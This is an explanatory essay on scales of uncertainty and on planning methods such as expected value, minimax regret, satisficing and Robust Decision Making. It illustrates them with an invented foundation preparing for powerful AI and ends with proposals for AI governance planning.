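# Levels of Uncertainty and Strategic Questions About Advanced AI

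## How policy analysts and corporate strategists grade uncertainty

Analysts grade a question's level of uncertainty by how much they know about its possible answers. At the lowest levels, they have a long record of past cases and understand the mechanism well enough to assign probabilities to the outcomes, as an insurer does with house fires. At higher levels, they can list the possible outcomes but cannot say how likely each one is, and at the highest, they cannot list the outcomes. Policy analysts developed such scales for environmental and transport planning, and management consultants developed their own for companies entering new markets. Questions about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) may fall at quite different levels, from how well next year's systems will perform to whether a very capable system could cause a catastrophe.

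The modern history of the subject starts with the American economist Frank Knight. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. Perfect competition ought to eliminate profit, and Knight explained its persistence by pointing to outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure. A firm can insure its warehouse against fire and book the premium as a cost, but it cannot insure against the public disliking a product that nobody has sold before. Later writers on decisions, among them Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa in 1957, adopted the two labels, using "decision under risk" for a choice with known probabilities and "decision under uncertainty" for a choice without them. Cooke (2014), in *Deep and shallow uncertainty in messaging climate change*, reads Knight differently, arguing that Knight's "uncertainty"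 simply meant subjective probability, a person's own degree of belief, and that Knight looked forward to a scientific way of putting numbers on it.

### Location, level and nature

Two categories are too few for most planning, because a planner who cannot state probabilities may still know a great deal. *Defining Uncertainty* (Walker, Harremoës and colleagues, 2003) sets out a finer scheme for people who use models to advise governments. Walker and colleagues complained that analysts in different fields use different words for the same kind of uncertainty and the same word for different kinds. They define uncertainty as any departure from the unachievable ideal of complete determinism, which covers more than missing information. New information can raise uncertainty when research shows that a process is more complicated than anyone had thought.

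An uncertainty can be described along three dimensions. Its location is where it arises in the analysis, its level is where it falls between full knowledge and total ignorance, and its nature is whether it comes from gaps in knowledge or from variability in the thing being studied.

Suppose a town must decide how high to build a flood wall along its river, and its engineers write a model that turns rainfall into river height and river height into damage. Context uncertainty concerns the boundaries of the problem. Perhaps the town should be asking where people ought to live, in which case the engineers would be answering the wrong question even with a perfect model of wall heights. Model-structure uncertainty concerns the equations, which might leave out something important like melting snow. (Walker and colleagues also count faults in the software and hardware that run the model, such as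 the flaw in an early Pentium processor that corrupted calculations.) Input uncertainty covers outside forces, like future rainfall or building upstream, and the data describing the river basin today. Parameter uncertainty concerns the constants in the equations, such as the share of rain that the soil absorbs, which engineers often set by adjusting the model until it reproduces past floods. Uncertainty from all these locations accumulates in the model's final estimate.

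Reducing the error in a forecasting model's structure can increase the error in its parameters. A simple flood model with few constants errs mostly in its structure, because it does not simulate reality well. Engineers can add constants until the model closely fits the historical floods. But if the flood records do not contain enough information to estimate those constants accurately, the error moves from the structure to the parameters, and the predictions may be worse than before. Engineers can check for this by testing the model against a separate set of floods.

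The level of uncertainty runs from determinism, an unattainable ideal in which everything is known precisely, to total ignorance. Next to determinism comes statistical uncertainty, which is any uncertainty that statistical terms can describe adequately. Measurement error is the simplest example, as when a river gauge reads slightly high or low, or engineers happen to sample an unusually dry decade. An analyst who considers only statistical uncertainty is assuming, often without noticing, that the relationships in the model describe the real process reasonably well and that the data represent the circumstances in which the model will be used. If either assumption fails, a deeper kind of uncertainty becomes more important and the error bars matter less. A century of river records gives the town a usable probability distribution only if the river behaves the same way over the next century.

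At the next level, scenario uncertainty, analysts can describe a range of possible outcomes but do not understand the mechanisms well enough to assign probabilities to them. A scenario here is a plausible and internally consistent account of how a system or the forces acting on it may develop. It rests on assumptions that usually cannot be verified.

Walker and colleagues distinguish statistical uncertainty, where analysts can spread probability over a continuum of outcomes, from scenario uncertainty, where they must choose which of several separate possibilities to study without saying how likely any of them is. For example, the river basin might be paved over, replanted with forest, or left as it is. Engineers facing scenario uncertainty have no probability distribution, so drawing wider error bars does not fix the analysis.

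The level beyond scenarios is recognised ignorance, where analysts know neither the relationships that drive the system nor its statistical properties, and have only a weak scientific basis for writing scenarios. Walker and colleagues divide it into reducible ignorance, which further research may resolve, and irreducible ignorance, or indeterminacy, where no research or development can supply enough knowledge of the essential relationships. The distinction bears on whether a decision-maker gains anything by waiting for more study. The scale ends with total ignorance, where people do not even know that they do not know. Its diagram ends in an open arrow because nobody can tell how far ignorance extends.

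To show why the level of uncertainty matters for planning, Walker and colleagues borrow a comparison that James Schlesinger drew at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Captain Cook, planning his voyage around the globe, could chart a straight course years in advance. Lewis and Clark, setting out to explore the western United States, expected many forks in the road but could not know what the forks would look like or when they would reach them. They needed a plan that would work in a variety of conditions or that they could easily change on the way. The comparison somewhat simplifies Cook's voyage, since he also sailed through waters that no European had mapped, but it separates two planning problems that are both called "uncertain".

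The last dimension, nature, is whether an uncertainty comes from variability or from imperfect knowledge. Anyone who tosses a fair coin knows that heads will come up half the time but cannot call the next toss, and no study will change that. Walker and colleagues call this variability uncertainty. With a bent coin, nobody yet knows how often it lands heads either. That second uncertainty is epistemic, and a few hundred tosses would shrink it. Their list of sources of variability includes the randomness of natural processes, the behaviour of individuals, the dynamics of whole societies and technological surprise, by which they mean breakthroughs and the unexpected side effects of new technologies. Including technological surprise implies that more research may not improve a forecast about a future technology. They concede, though, that it can be difficult to tell which part of an uncertainty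 is reducible and which part is inherent.

The three dimensions combine into a matrix, with locations down the side and levels and natures across the top. Analysts fill it in as an inventory of uncertainties, and one location can have several levels. Walker and colleagues did not apply the matrix to a real case in the paper, and left that as the next step.

### Four levels for company strategy

Corporate strategists developed their own scale by a different route. As consultants at McKinsey, Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie had seen that executives tend to treat the world as either predictable or wholly unpredictable, and their 1997 *Harvard Business Review* article, *Strategy Under Uncertainty*, starts from this habit. Executives who assume the world is predictable hide their doubts inside a single forecast, while those who assume it is unpredictable abandon analysis and either go with their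 gut or put off deciding. Kenneth Olsen, president of the computer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, underestimated uncertainty in 1977, for example, when he announced that nobody had a reason to keep a computer at home, although industry experts were already discussing the possibility of such a market.

The four levels that Courtney and colleagues define apply only to residual uncertainty, which is what remains after the best possible analysis. A company may not know a rival's plans to expand capacity, or how demand for a familiar product responds to its price, but if analysis could settle these questions, they are not part of residual uncertainty.

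At level 1, a clear-enough future, managers can make a single forecast precise enough to settle the strategy. An example is a large airline that faces a cheap, no-frills competitor at one of its hub airports. The airline needs to know how many customers care mainly about price, what the newcomer's costs are on each route and what its goals are. The airline can find this out through market research, though that may be expensive, and then build a confident case for matching the low fares, ignoring them or fighting the newcomer.

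At Level 2, alternate futures, the future will be one of a few discrete outcomes. In late 1995, for example, American long-distance telephone companies were planning to enter local markets while a bill to deregulate the industry was pending in Congress. Observers knew roughly what the new rules would be, but not whether the bill would pass or how quickly the rules would take effect if it did. The right time to invest in networks depended on both. Analysis at this level may help establish the probability of each outcome, but it cannot identify which one will occur.

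At level 3, the future could fall anywhere within a range, and no points in that range stand out as natural scenarios. For example, a European maker of consumer goods is deciding whether to sell in India, and the best market research can only narrow the share of potential customers who would buy to between 10% and 30%. The company would enter far more aggressively if it knew that the figure was close to 30%.

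At Level 4, true ambiguity, managers cannot identify even the range of possible outcomes. Companies considering major investments in Russia in 1992 could not outline the laws that would govern property and transactions, and did not know whether supply chains would hold or what people would buy. A political assassination or a currency default could also have changed the whole system in ways nobody had foreseen.

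Courtney and colleagues think that at least half of all strategy problems belong to levels 2 and 3, and most of the rest to level 1. They think level 4 problems are rare and tend to move to one of the other levels over time. They base these proportions on their consulting experience and give no count of cases. The scale's criterion is more durable than these estimates. A problem belongs to level 1 if what managers still do not know would make no difference to their choice, even if they do not know a great deal.

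### Deep uncertainty and a joint scale

Neither scale has a good place for a situation common in public policy, in which two groups of experts hold confident but contradictory views of how a system works. The decision-maker then has no agreed model to use.

The idea of deep uncertainty covers this case. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a RAND study of how to plan for the very long term, say that deep uncertainty exists where analysts lack knowledge, or the parties to a decision lack agreement, about one or more of the following:

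- the conceptual model, meaning how the main forces that will shape the future relate to one another;
- the probability distributions for the key variables and parameters in that model;
- how to value the different outcomes.

Under this definition, disagreement counts as much as ignorance, and either one about a single item is enough. People who accept the same model and the same odds but disagree about which outcome is better are therefore in deep uncertainty too. Walker and colleagues had deliberately left values out because they were grading uncertainty from a modeller's point of view. Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, traces deep uncertainty to limits on how well anyone can predict a complex system, to stakeholders who see the system and its problem differently, and to the fact that such systems keep changing and nobody understands them completely.

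*Deep Uncertainty*, an encyclopedia entry by Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel (2013), brings together the policy and business traditions. It places five levels between complete certainty and total ignorance, based on what people know about the future world, the model of the system, the outcomes and the weights that stakeholders put on those outcomes. At level 1, analysts admit that they are not certain but do not measure their uncertainty. They typically just change the numbers in the model slightly to see whether the answer changes. Level 2 is statistical uncertainty, which may be expressed as a trend forecast with a confidence interval or as several scenarios with probabilities. At level 3, analysts can rank scenarios by likelihood but cannot give them probabilities. The entry's example is a ranking of three scenarios for air travel, each with its own assumption about economic growth.

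At level 4 analysts can list many plausible futures but cannot rank them, either because they do not understand the mechanism or because the decision-makers do not agree on a ranking. At level 5 they know only that they do not know. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel connect level 5 with the writer Nassim Taleb's black swans, extreme events that nothing in the past pointed to and that people can explain only afterwards. They also give an example of how a single chain of events can mix levels. Some people had forecast the American mortgage crisis of 2007, but most did not expect the deep global recession that followed through a credit crunch and bank failures.

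Deep uncertainty covers the upper levels of this scale. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel use the term for uncertainties that probabilities cannot handle, mainly cases where the model structure is in doubt or experts cannot agree on the probabilities. Their account of level 4 closely follows the RAND definition, and level 5 is deeper. Level 3 is a borderline case because a ranking gives some information about likelihood. Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel also quote the policy analyst Edward Quade, who held that stochastic uncertainties are "among the least of our worries" compared with doubts about the state of the world and human behaviour.

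Quade counted subjective probabilities as stochastic, however, so one expert's considered estimate would be enough to classify a question's uncertainty as shallow. The uncertainty is deeper when other equally qualified experts give very different estimates and nobody can say who is right. Cooke complains that people frequently invoke deep uncertainty to disable quantification. The definition does invite that abuse, because someone can always be found to disagree. A fair use of the term therefore needs some reason to think that the disagreement would survive a careful comparison of the evidence.

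Set side by side, the three scales line up only roughly.

| What analysts can say | Walker and colleagues, 2003 | Courtney and colleagues, 1997 | Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | Determinism | No level | Complete certainty |
| One forecast, good enough to act on | Statistical uncertainty, where it is small | Level 1: a clear-enough future | Level 1: a clear enough future |
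| Outcomes with probabilities | Statistical uncertainty | Level 2, where analysis yields probabilities | Level 2: alternate futures with probabilities |
| Outcomes in order of likelihood, without probabilities | Between statistical and scenario uncertainty | Level 2 (a few futures) or level 3 (a range) | Level 3: alternate futures with ranking |
| Possible outcomes, in no order | Scenario uncertainty | Level 2 (a few futures) or level 3 (a range) | Level 4: multiplicity of futures |
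| Only that they do not know | Recognised ignorance | Level 4: true ambiguity | Level 5: unknown future |
| Nothing, not even that something is missing | Total ignorance | No level | Total ignorance |

The level numbers on the two scales do not match, and mixing them up causes errors. Courtney and colleagues use level 2 for a few discrete futures and level 3 for a continuous range, while the 2013 scale of Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel separates the two levels by whether probabilities are available. A continuous forecast with a confidence interval is therefore level 2 on the 2013 scale, but the consultants would call it level 3 if the interval were wide enough to change the strategy. A bill that will either pass or fail, with odds nobody can state, is level 2 for the consultants and level 3 or 4 for the policy analysts. The 2003 scheme from Walker and colleagues reverses the consultants' order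 on this point, treating a continuum as shallower uncertainty than a set of discrete possibilities. "Level 4" is the most misleading label, because on one scale it means that analysts can list many futures and on the other that they cannot list any. Names such as scenario uncertainty and recognised ignorance are safer because they describe what the analyst is missing.

### Objections to the 2003 scheme

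In the most detailed criticism, *To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined?* (2006), the environmental modellers Norton, Brown and Mysiak object that a modeller's view of uncertainty leaves out the steps before and after the model runs. Before it runs, someone has to turn a goal such as a healthy river into criteria and then into measurable quantities. Afterwards, someone has to combine people's preferences about the results, for example through cost-benefit analysis. Perhaps the most important uncertainties arise in those steps.

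They also doubt that the levels form a proper order. If uncertainty is a state of confidence, then a person can be certain and wrong, and a person in total ignorance may feel no doubt at all. Total ignorance is then a different kind of thing from the other levels and cannot be the far end of the same scale. The scheme also omits well-established methods that fall between "statistical" and "not statistical", such as simple bounds that separate possible values from impossible ones. Their main practical complaints are that the scheme does not connect any class of uncertainty to a method for analysing it, and that sorting uncertainties into boxes encourages people to treat their effects as additive when they may amplify one another.

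The original group replied in the same issue of the journal. In *Response to "To what extent, and how, might uncertainty be defined"*, Krayer von Krauss, Walker and colleagues (2006) say that the scheme is for identifying and communicating uncertainty, and that working out how uncertainties propagate and what they mean for a decision are separate tasks. They agree that interactions are of key importance. They also report that the Dutch environmental assessment agency regularly used the scheme within a larger guidance system, alongside a checklist and a set of analytical methods, which partly answers the criticism that it is impractical.

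They concede that experts may not apply the scheme consistently. When researchers used it to question experts about genetically modified crops, the experts' opinions of the uncertainty varied widely. Because the definitions are broad, the researchers could not easily tell whether the experts disagreed about the crops or read the terms differently. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues suggest asking experts to justify their answers, which they say helps to some extent. The same problem affects any use of these scales. Two people who assign different levels to the same question may not disagree about the world, so a grade is of little use without the reasons for it.

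In an exchange that bears directly on forecasts, Norton and colleagues point out that nobody can evaluate the uncertainty in an extrapolation without either running experiments in the new region or assuming, without testing, that the system will keep behaving regularly there. Krayer von Krauss and colleagues reply that their scheme already covers this. Depending on the case, an analysis that rests on such untested assumptions could have scenario uncertainty in its structure, inputs and parameters, and therefore in its results, however well the curve fits the past.

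### Two rules for assigning a level

A level of uncertainty applies to a specific question, asked for a given decision and time horizon, and not to a subject as broad as "the climate" or "AI". Walker and colleagues quote an example of how the horizon matters from a textbook on risk analysis. A statistician can compile a precise distribution of the weights of all babies born in Washington, D.C. in 2000, but may be quite unsure of the same distribution for 2020.

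The level of uncertainty depends as much on the decision being made as on the date in question. The McKinsey version of *Strategy under uncertainty* (Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie, 2000) gives the example of Federal Express entering a stable delivery industry with an overnight service. Federal Express faced level 3 uncertainty because its consultants could identify only a broad range of possible demand. Its established rival, United Parcel Service, faced level 2 uncertainty about the same event, because the overnight service would either succeed or fail, and UPS might or might not have to offer one too. Similarly, a company ordering chips for next quarter and a government planning its schools for 2040 can both ask how capable AI will be, but they may face different levels of uncertainty.

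The other rule is that a question can have statistical uncertainty in its parameters while its model structure remains unknown. The matrix allows for this because it grades each location separately. Walker and colleagues add that ignorance in one location may override statistical uncertainty in another, or may be irrelevant if it affects only a minor component. The town's engineers might estimate to within a few per cent how much rain the soil absorbs and still not know whether their equations will hold once the upper valley has been built over. Their narrow error bar depends on the model being correct and does not measure how likely that is.

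## How the right planning method changes with the level

The level of uncertainty determines which calculations a planner can do, and an invented example shows how. A charitable foundation has a fixed budget for preparing society for powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most of the work people now do. Plan A pays for work with quick results, such as training the officials who already oversee AI. Plan B builds institutions slowly, for example an international inspectorate with its own experts. Plan C is a mixture. The good that each plan does depends on when powerful AI arrives, and the foundation scores it like this:

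| Plan | AI arrives soon | AI arrives in the middle period | AI arrives late |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: quick work | 100 | 40 | 10 |
| B: slow institution-building | 5 | 45 | 100 |
| C: mixture | 60 | 60 | 60 |

On this scale, the foundation would value a guaranteed 60 the same as an even chance of 20 or 100. If half the money did half as much good as the full budget, an even split between A and B would score only 52.5, 42.5 and 55. Plan C scores higher because the example assumes that the two kinds of work help each other, for instance because the trained officials go on to staff the inspectorate.

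The methods below are for a foundation that does not know the arrival date. If it did, it would read down the right column and choose A, C or B.

### Planning with probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives "soon" a probability of 0.5, the middle period 0.3 and "late" 0.2. The expected value of a plan is the average of its scores, weighted by these probabilities. For plan A that is 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 + 0.2 × 10 = 64. Plan B comes to 36 and plan C to 60, so the foundation should choose A. Another forecaster gives the same three futures probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected values are then 37 for A, 64.5 for B and 60 for C, so the foundation should choose B.

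The foundation can also work out how far forecasters may disagree before the choice changes. Call the probability of "soon" *s* and keep the middle period at 0.3, which leaves 0.7 − *s* for "late". The expected values are then:

- plan A: 100*s* + 12 + 10(0.7 − *s*) = 19 + 90*s*
- plan B: 5*s* + 13.5 + 100(0.7 − *s*) = 83.5 − 95*s*
- plan C: 60, whatever *s* is

Plan A beats C when *s* is above 41/90, or about 0.46. Plan B beats C when *s* is below 23.5/95, or about 0.25. Between those thresholds, C is the best plan.

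A forecaster who puts "soon" at 0.3 and one who puts it at 0.4 can therefore disagree about AI and still agree on what to fund. Without C, they would have to settle their disagreement first, because the choice between A and B switches at 0.35. The forecasters at 0.5 and 0.2 cannot agree so easily, because both thresholds lie between their estimates. They might still accept C as a compromise, since each would expect to lose less than 5 points by giving up their own favourite for C, compared with about 28 for the other's favourite.

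More forecasting is therefore worth paying for only if it could move someone across a threshold. A foundation whose forecasters' estimates all lie between 0.25 and 0.46 already has a clear-enough future by the test Courtney, Kirkland and Viguerie use for their lowest level of uncertainty, even though nobody knows when powerful AI will come.

The foundation can rule out a plan even if forecasters can only rank the futures by likelihood. Suppose they all say that "soon" is at least as likely as the middle period, and the middle period at least as likely as "late", but give no probabilities. Within this ranking, late arrival is most likely when each future has a probability of one third, and A and B are then both worth 50. Any other probabilities that fit the ranking raise A and lower B. B is therefore worth at most 50, and the foundation can drop it, since C is always worth 60. The foundation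 cannot choose between A and C, because A may be worth anything from 50 to 100.

### Planning without probabilities

Under scenario uncertainty, the foundation has only the table. One common approach uses regret, the gap between what a plan achieves in a given future and what the best plan for that future would achieve. If AI arrives late, plan A scores 10 and the best plan scores 100, so A's regret is 90.

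| Plan | Regret: soon | Regret: middle period | Regret: late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 20 | 90 | 90 |
| B | 95 | 15 | 0 | 95 |
| C | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Planners who follow the rule called minimax regret choose the plan whose largest regret is smallest, which here is C.

Other planners set a pass mark and look for a plan that reaches it in every future. Economists call this satisficing, a word Herbert Simon used for accepting an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. With a pass mark of 50, plans A and B each fail in two of the three futures, and only C passes in all three.

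C is an unusually lucky compromise, however. The even split of the budget, which scores 52.5, 42.5 and 55, is a harder case. Its expected value is always halfway between A's and B's, so it can never beat both, whatever the probabilities. Yet if the choice is among A, B and the split, the split has the smallest maximum regret, at 47.5. This is where the two approaches really disagree. A planner who is willing to state any probabilities at all would never have a reason to prefer the split, while one who follows minimax regret would choose it as protection against a loss of 90 or more.

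### Planning when the list is incomplete

Under recognised ignorance, the foundation also suspects that the table is missing a column. Suppose that in the missing future, governments sign a treaty halting work on powerful AI, and the treaty's survival depends on inspectors who are already trained. In hindsight, A might score 0, B 160 and C 45. Adding this column raises C's largest regret from 40 to 115 and A's to 160, while B's stays at 95. Plan B now has the smallest maximum regret, and no plan scores at least 50 in every future.

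The foundation could not have done this calculation in advance, because it had not thought of the treaty. It can reserve some probability for "something else", but calculating an expected value also requires scoring each plan in that future, and nobody can do that for a future they cannot describe. Regret has the same problem, since it depends on the best plan for that future.

The table is also biased against caution. A plan D that spends 70% of the money on C and keeps the rest in a bank, earning nothing, would score 42 in all three futures. C beats it in each one, so it loses under every rule above. The reserve is valuable only in futures that the table leaves out. A foundation that takes its ignorance seriously has to keep money back, or avoid commitments it cannot reverse, for reasons outside its table.

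A possible reply is that plans that do acceptably in every listed future will probably avoid disaster in the unlisted ones too. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) raise this argument in *Tough enough?*, a philosophical assessment of robust planning, but say they are not sure they would endorse it. The treaty example gives a reason to doubt it, because C did well in every listed future but was mediocre in unlisted ones.

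### Robust Decision Making

Three futures can be described one by one, but real policy problems have dozens of uncertain quantities, which produce thousands of possible futures. Analysts at RAND developed Robust Decision Making (RDM) around 2000 for problems of that size. In RDM, analysts run a computer model many times under different assumptions to find out when a proposed plan fails, rather than relying on the model's predictions.

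1. The people who must decide, together with the analysts, list what they want to achieve, what actions they could take, what they cannot control, and how these things affect one another. The last list becomes a simulation model.
2. The analysts run each candidate plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures, each with its own combination of uncertain values.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where a plan meets its goals from those where it fails. Statistical programs look for a short description of the failures, such as "demand grows quickly and construction takes over five years".
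4. They ask how likely those conditions would have to be before another plan became the better choice. The thresholds of 0.25 and 0.46 in the foundation's case answer this kind of question.
5. They revise the plan to repair its weaknesses and test it again.

RDM uses probabilities only at step 4, if at all. Analysts who use expected value must agree on the probabilities before they can compare plans. With RDM, people who disagree about the future can start from the same plans and first find out whether their disagreement affects the choice.

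Mogensen and Thorstad illustrate the method with a study of climate policy that David Robalino and Robert Lempert published in 2000. Robalino and Lempert asked whether governments should combine a carbon tax with subsidies for clean technology or use the tax alone. They built a model in which many simulated energy users choose technologies, learn from one another and differ in their tastes. Thirty of the model's inputs were uncertain. They kept only combinations of inputs that reproduced the economic growth and energy use of the previous fifty years, and a search program picked out 1,611 of these that differed from one another as much as possible. Although all of them matched the past, their projections of emissions in the mid-twenty-first century differed by up to a factor of ten.

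Robalino and Lempert then measured each policy's regret in each future. Subsidies alone did consistently worse than the tax. The tax alone did best when climate damage was small and clean technology spread easily by itself, and the combination did best otherwise. The combination had little regret even where the tax did best, but the tax had considerable regret elsewhere. Because this comparison varied only a few of the thirty inputs, the researchers used a program to search the rest for a counterexample and found none.

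An RDM analysis for the foundation would replace the three columns with a model that varies the year AI arrives, the time a new inspectorate needs to hire staff, and the share of trained officials who leave for industry. Suppose plan C fell below 50 mainly when AI arrived within four years and hiring took more than three. The foundation could then fund the quick work first, or borrow inspectors from an existing agency, and test the revised plan against all the futures again in case the change had created another weakness.

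### Plans that change on a signal

Many plans are robust because they include rules for changing course. An adaptive plan has a first set of actions, signposts to watch, and further actions to take if a signpost appears. To choose the signposts, planners list the assumptions the plan can't succeed without and ask which might fail during its lifetime. They can then act to make failure less likely, prepare a fallback, or monitor the assumption.

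Suppose the foundation starts with plan C, learns after spending half its money that powerful AI will arrive late, and moves the other half into plan B. If the scores combine in proportion to the money spent on each plan, its score in that future rises from 60 to 80 and its regret falls from 40 to 20. If powerful AI arrives early, the signpost may appear too late for the remaining money to help, which would leave the score at 60 and the plan's largest regret at 40. Signposts help most in futures that leave time to respond, so the plan's first actions have to prepare for futures that don't.

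Signposts can also be wrong or late. Laboratories may keep their most advanced systems secret, and an outside funder would then see the signal only when everyone else does. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes how false alarms make the triggers less credible and create pressure to relax them, while missed alarms let harm build up unnoticed.

### Is "good enough everywhere" a sound rule?

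RDM's developers say that under deep uncertainty, planners may do better to look for plans that perform acceptably across a wide range of futures than for the plan that is best on one forecast. Mogensen and Thorstad call this norm robust satisficing and raise two challenges to it, asking whether it relies on hidden probabilities and why anyone should settle for "good enough".

The philosopher John Broome advises governments facing climate change to make their best guess at the uncertain probabilities and maximise expected value. But a plan chosen this way may do badly, or even catastrophically, under other probabilities that the evidence does not exclude. For example, a foundation that trusts the forecaster who estimates 0.5 will choose plan A, but if the forecaster who estimates 0.2 is right, A is worth 27.5 points less than plan B.

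To turn this worry into a rule, though, a planner has to say that a plan does badly on many of the admissible probabilities and well on few. "Many" and "few" require a way to measure how much of the set each group takes up, and that measure looks like a probability. If it is one, deep uncertainty disappears. Suppose the foundation thinks its two forecasters are equally likely to be right. Its own probability of "soon" must then be 0.35, halfway between their 0.5 and 0.2, and it can go back to calculating expected values. The statistician Leonard Savage used this argument against the idea of being uncertain about probabilities.

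Mogensen and Thorstad suggest an answer to this argument, which assumes that exactly one set of probabilities is correct and that the planner does not know which. But many philosophers who work on imprecise probabilities, which use a range of numbers in place of a single one, deny that any single number is correct when the evidence is poor. They think the range itself is the right response. On their view, a measure of how much of the range supports a plan is not the probability of anything, because no number in the range is the correct one.

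Mogensen and Thorstad are not sure how many people this answer will persuade. Writers on deep uncertainty often call the probabilities "unknown", which implies that correct ones exist. The answer also fails when planners count futures instead of probabilities, as RDM analysts usually do, because exactly one of the futures will happen. In that case, Mogensen and Thorstad think it is harder to rebut the charge that planners are tacitly relying on probabilities.

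The foundation's table shows how hidden probabilities can affect a choice. If the foundation weights its three futures equally, plan C averages 60 and the others 50. If it splits "late" into "late" and "very late", with the same scores in both, plan B averages 62.5 and wins. The winner changes only because the foundation divided the calendar differently. Requiring a plan to pass in every future avoids the problem, because the number of futures no longer matters, but few real plans pass everywhere.

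The other challenge is that robustness does not require satisficing. A planner could instead choose the plan that is *best* on the largest share of the admissible probabilities, as the management scientist Martin Starr proposed in the 1960s. Suppose a committee's forecasts are spread evenly over every value of *s* from 0 to 0.7. Plan C is the best plan for about 30% of the forecasters, and A and B are each best for about 35%, so C comes last under Starr's rule. But C wins easily under robust satisficing, because all of the forecasters expect it to score at least 50, and only about half expect that of A or of B.

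Mogensen and Thorstad defend the satisficing version by comparing the two rules to voting systems. Choosing the plan that is best for the most forecasters is like plurality voting, where each voter names one favourite. Choosing the plan that is acceptable to the most is like approval voting, where voters tick every candidate they find acceptable. Plurality voting suffers from vote-splitting. In their example, a combined climate policy beats a tax by 60% to 40%. If voters are instead offered two versions of the combination, with larger and smaller subsidies, its supporters split 30 to 30 and the tax wins. Policies are especially vulnerable to this because anyone can divide a policy into as many versions as they like. Under approval voting, most supporters of one version would also tick the other.

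This defence works only if the pass mark is fixed in advance, but RDM analysts usually judge a plan by its regret, which depends on what other plans are available. Adding a long-shot plan that scores 0, 0 and 170 to the foundation's table raises the best possible score in the late future, which raises C's regret there to 110. Plan B's largest regret is still 95, so B replaces C as the winner, even though the long shot itself loses to B with a largest regret of 100. With a fixed pass mark of 50, adding the long shot changes nothing, and C is still the only plan that passes in every future.

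Another reason Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed mark is that a catastrophe is bad in absolute terms. If an unstoppable runaway greenhouse effect were about to make the Earth uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, but people would still call the outcome a catastrophe. RDM's developers favour regret because decision-makers want choices that will not look foolish afterwards. For a funder worried about extinction, that reason seems weaker than Mogensen and Thorstad's.

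Planners still need a basis for choosing a fixed pass mark. At 60, plan C passes in every future, and at 61 it passes in none, while A and B each pass in one. Mogensen and Thorstad see a larger obstacle in other voting systems that need no pass mark and may be better than approval voting. They also point out that nobody can yet settle the dispute from results, because the long-term plans made with these methods have not had time to succeed or fail. They reasonably conclude that the rule deserves further work. The rule is most convincing when one plan clears a meaningful mark in every future, and becomes less convincing as planners have to trade failures in some futures against successes in others.

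### Proposals for AI policy

Outside AI, these methods are well established. RAND's analysts use RDM for water supply, energy and coastal protection, according to RAND's *Expert Insights*. Lempert, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) describe in *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* how the United Nations climate panel has increasingly used such methods over twenty-five years to include policy-relevant findings held with lower confidence. Lempert, who helped develop RDM, argues more generally in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025) that analysis built on predictions can undermine trust and hinder good decisions.

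Several authors have applied the reasoning to AI without the simulations. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that performs most economically valuable work at or above human level. Language models largely drafted this RAND report under the researchers' direction. The report advises governments to use these forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely it is, and Sarma and colleagues think AI planning should work the same way.

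They also want explicit triggers for revising a plan. If AI systems could complete software projects of several weeks by themselves, or if AI substantially automated more than half of AI research, planners would have to revise the assumptions behind their slower scenarios. They think some decisions need no trigger, such as continuing to invest in innovation, which they recommend whatever the timeline. They still see some use for prediction, because they think trends in computing power and investment are informative about the near term.

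Mengesha draws on RDM more directly and applies it to frontier AI safety policies, in which AI companies state which capabilities would lead them to add safeguards or hold back a system. The triggers in each policy govern only that company's conduct, and the policies include little about what everyone else should do if prevention fails. Mengesha proposes a public registry of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans to find gaps and conflicts, and regulators could reward good plans, for example with access to public computing power.

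The argument for the registry depends on how people behave when they do not know where a danger lies. In experiments on climate cooperation, participants stopped contributing when they were uncertain where a catastrophic threshold was, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Each expected the others to hold back. Publishing planned responses might help, but a company that gains bargaining power from ambiguity has little reason to file an honest plan. Mengesha recognises this problem and suggests financial bonds that a company would forfeit if it failed to act on its own trigger.

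Robust aims also appear in strategy papers that involve no modelling. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritize avoiding strategic disaster whatever course AGI takes, and keeping its options open afterwards. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to work out the most likely actions and payoffs in several versions of an AGI race. Such a game needs an assumption about what each side wants, whereas an exploratory model would vary that assumption along with the others.

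The more ambitious proposal is to build such an exploratory model, with governments, AI companies, campaign groups and users simulated as separate agents, each pursuing its own goals. Its advocates would vary the speed of AI progress, the behaviour of rival states and the supply of chips, then test packages of measures, such as safety rules and research funding, against tens of thousands of futures. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a full RDM analysis of AI governance.

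The main difficulty is probably the model. Robalino and Lempert could discard any version of theirs that failed to reproduce fifty years of economic history. No comparable record exists for AI that does most human work, so modellers would have much less reason to rule anything out, and there may be no plan that survives every conceivable future. RDM can handle uncertain numbers without a validated model by testing plans against a wide range of assumptions. But if every version of the model leaves out the same mechanism, running it ten thousand times will not reveal the omission. If several institutes borrowed the same model, they would all share its omissions, a risk they avoid today by planning separately.

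## Short-run trends in AI capability

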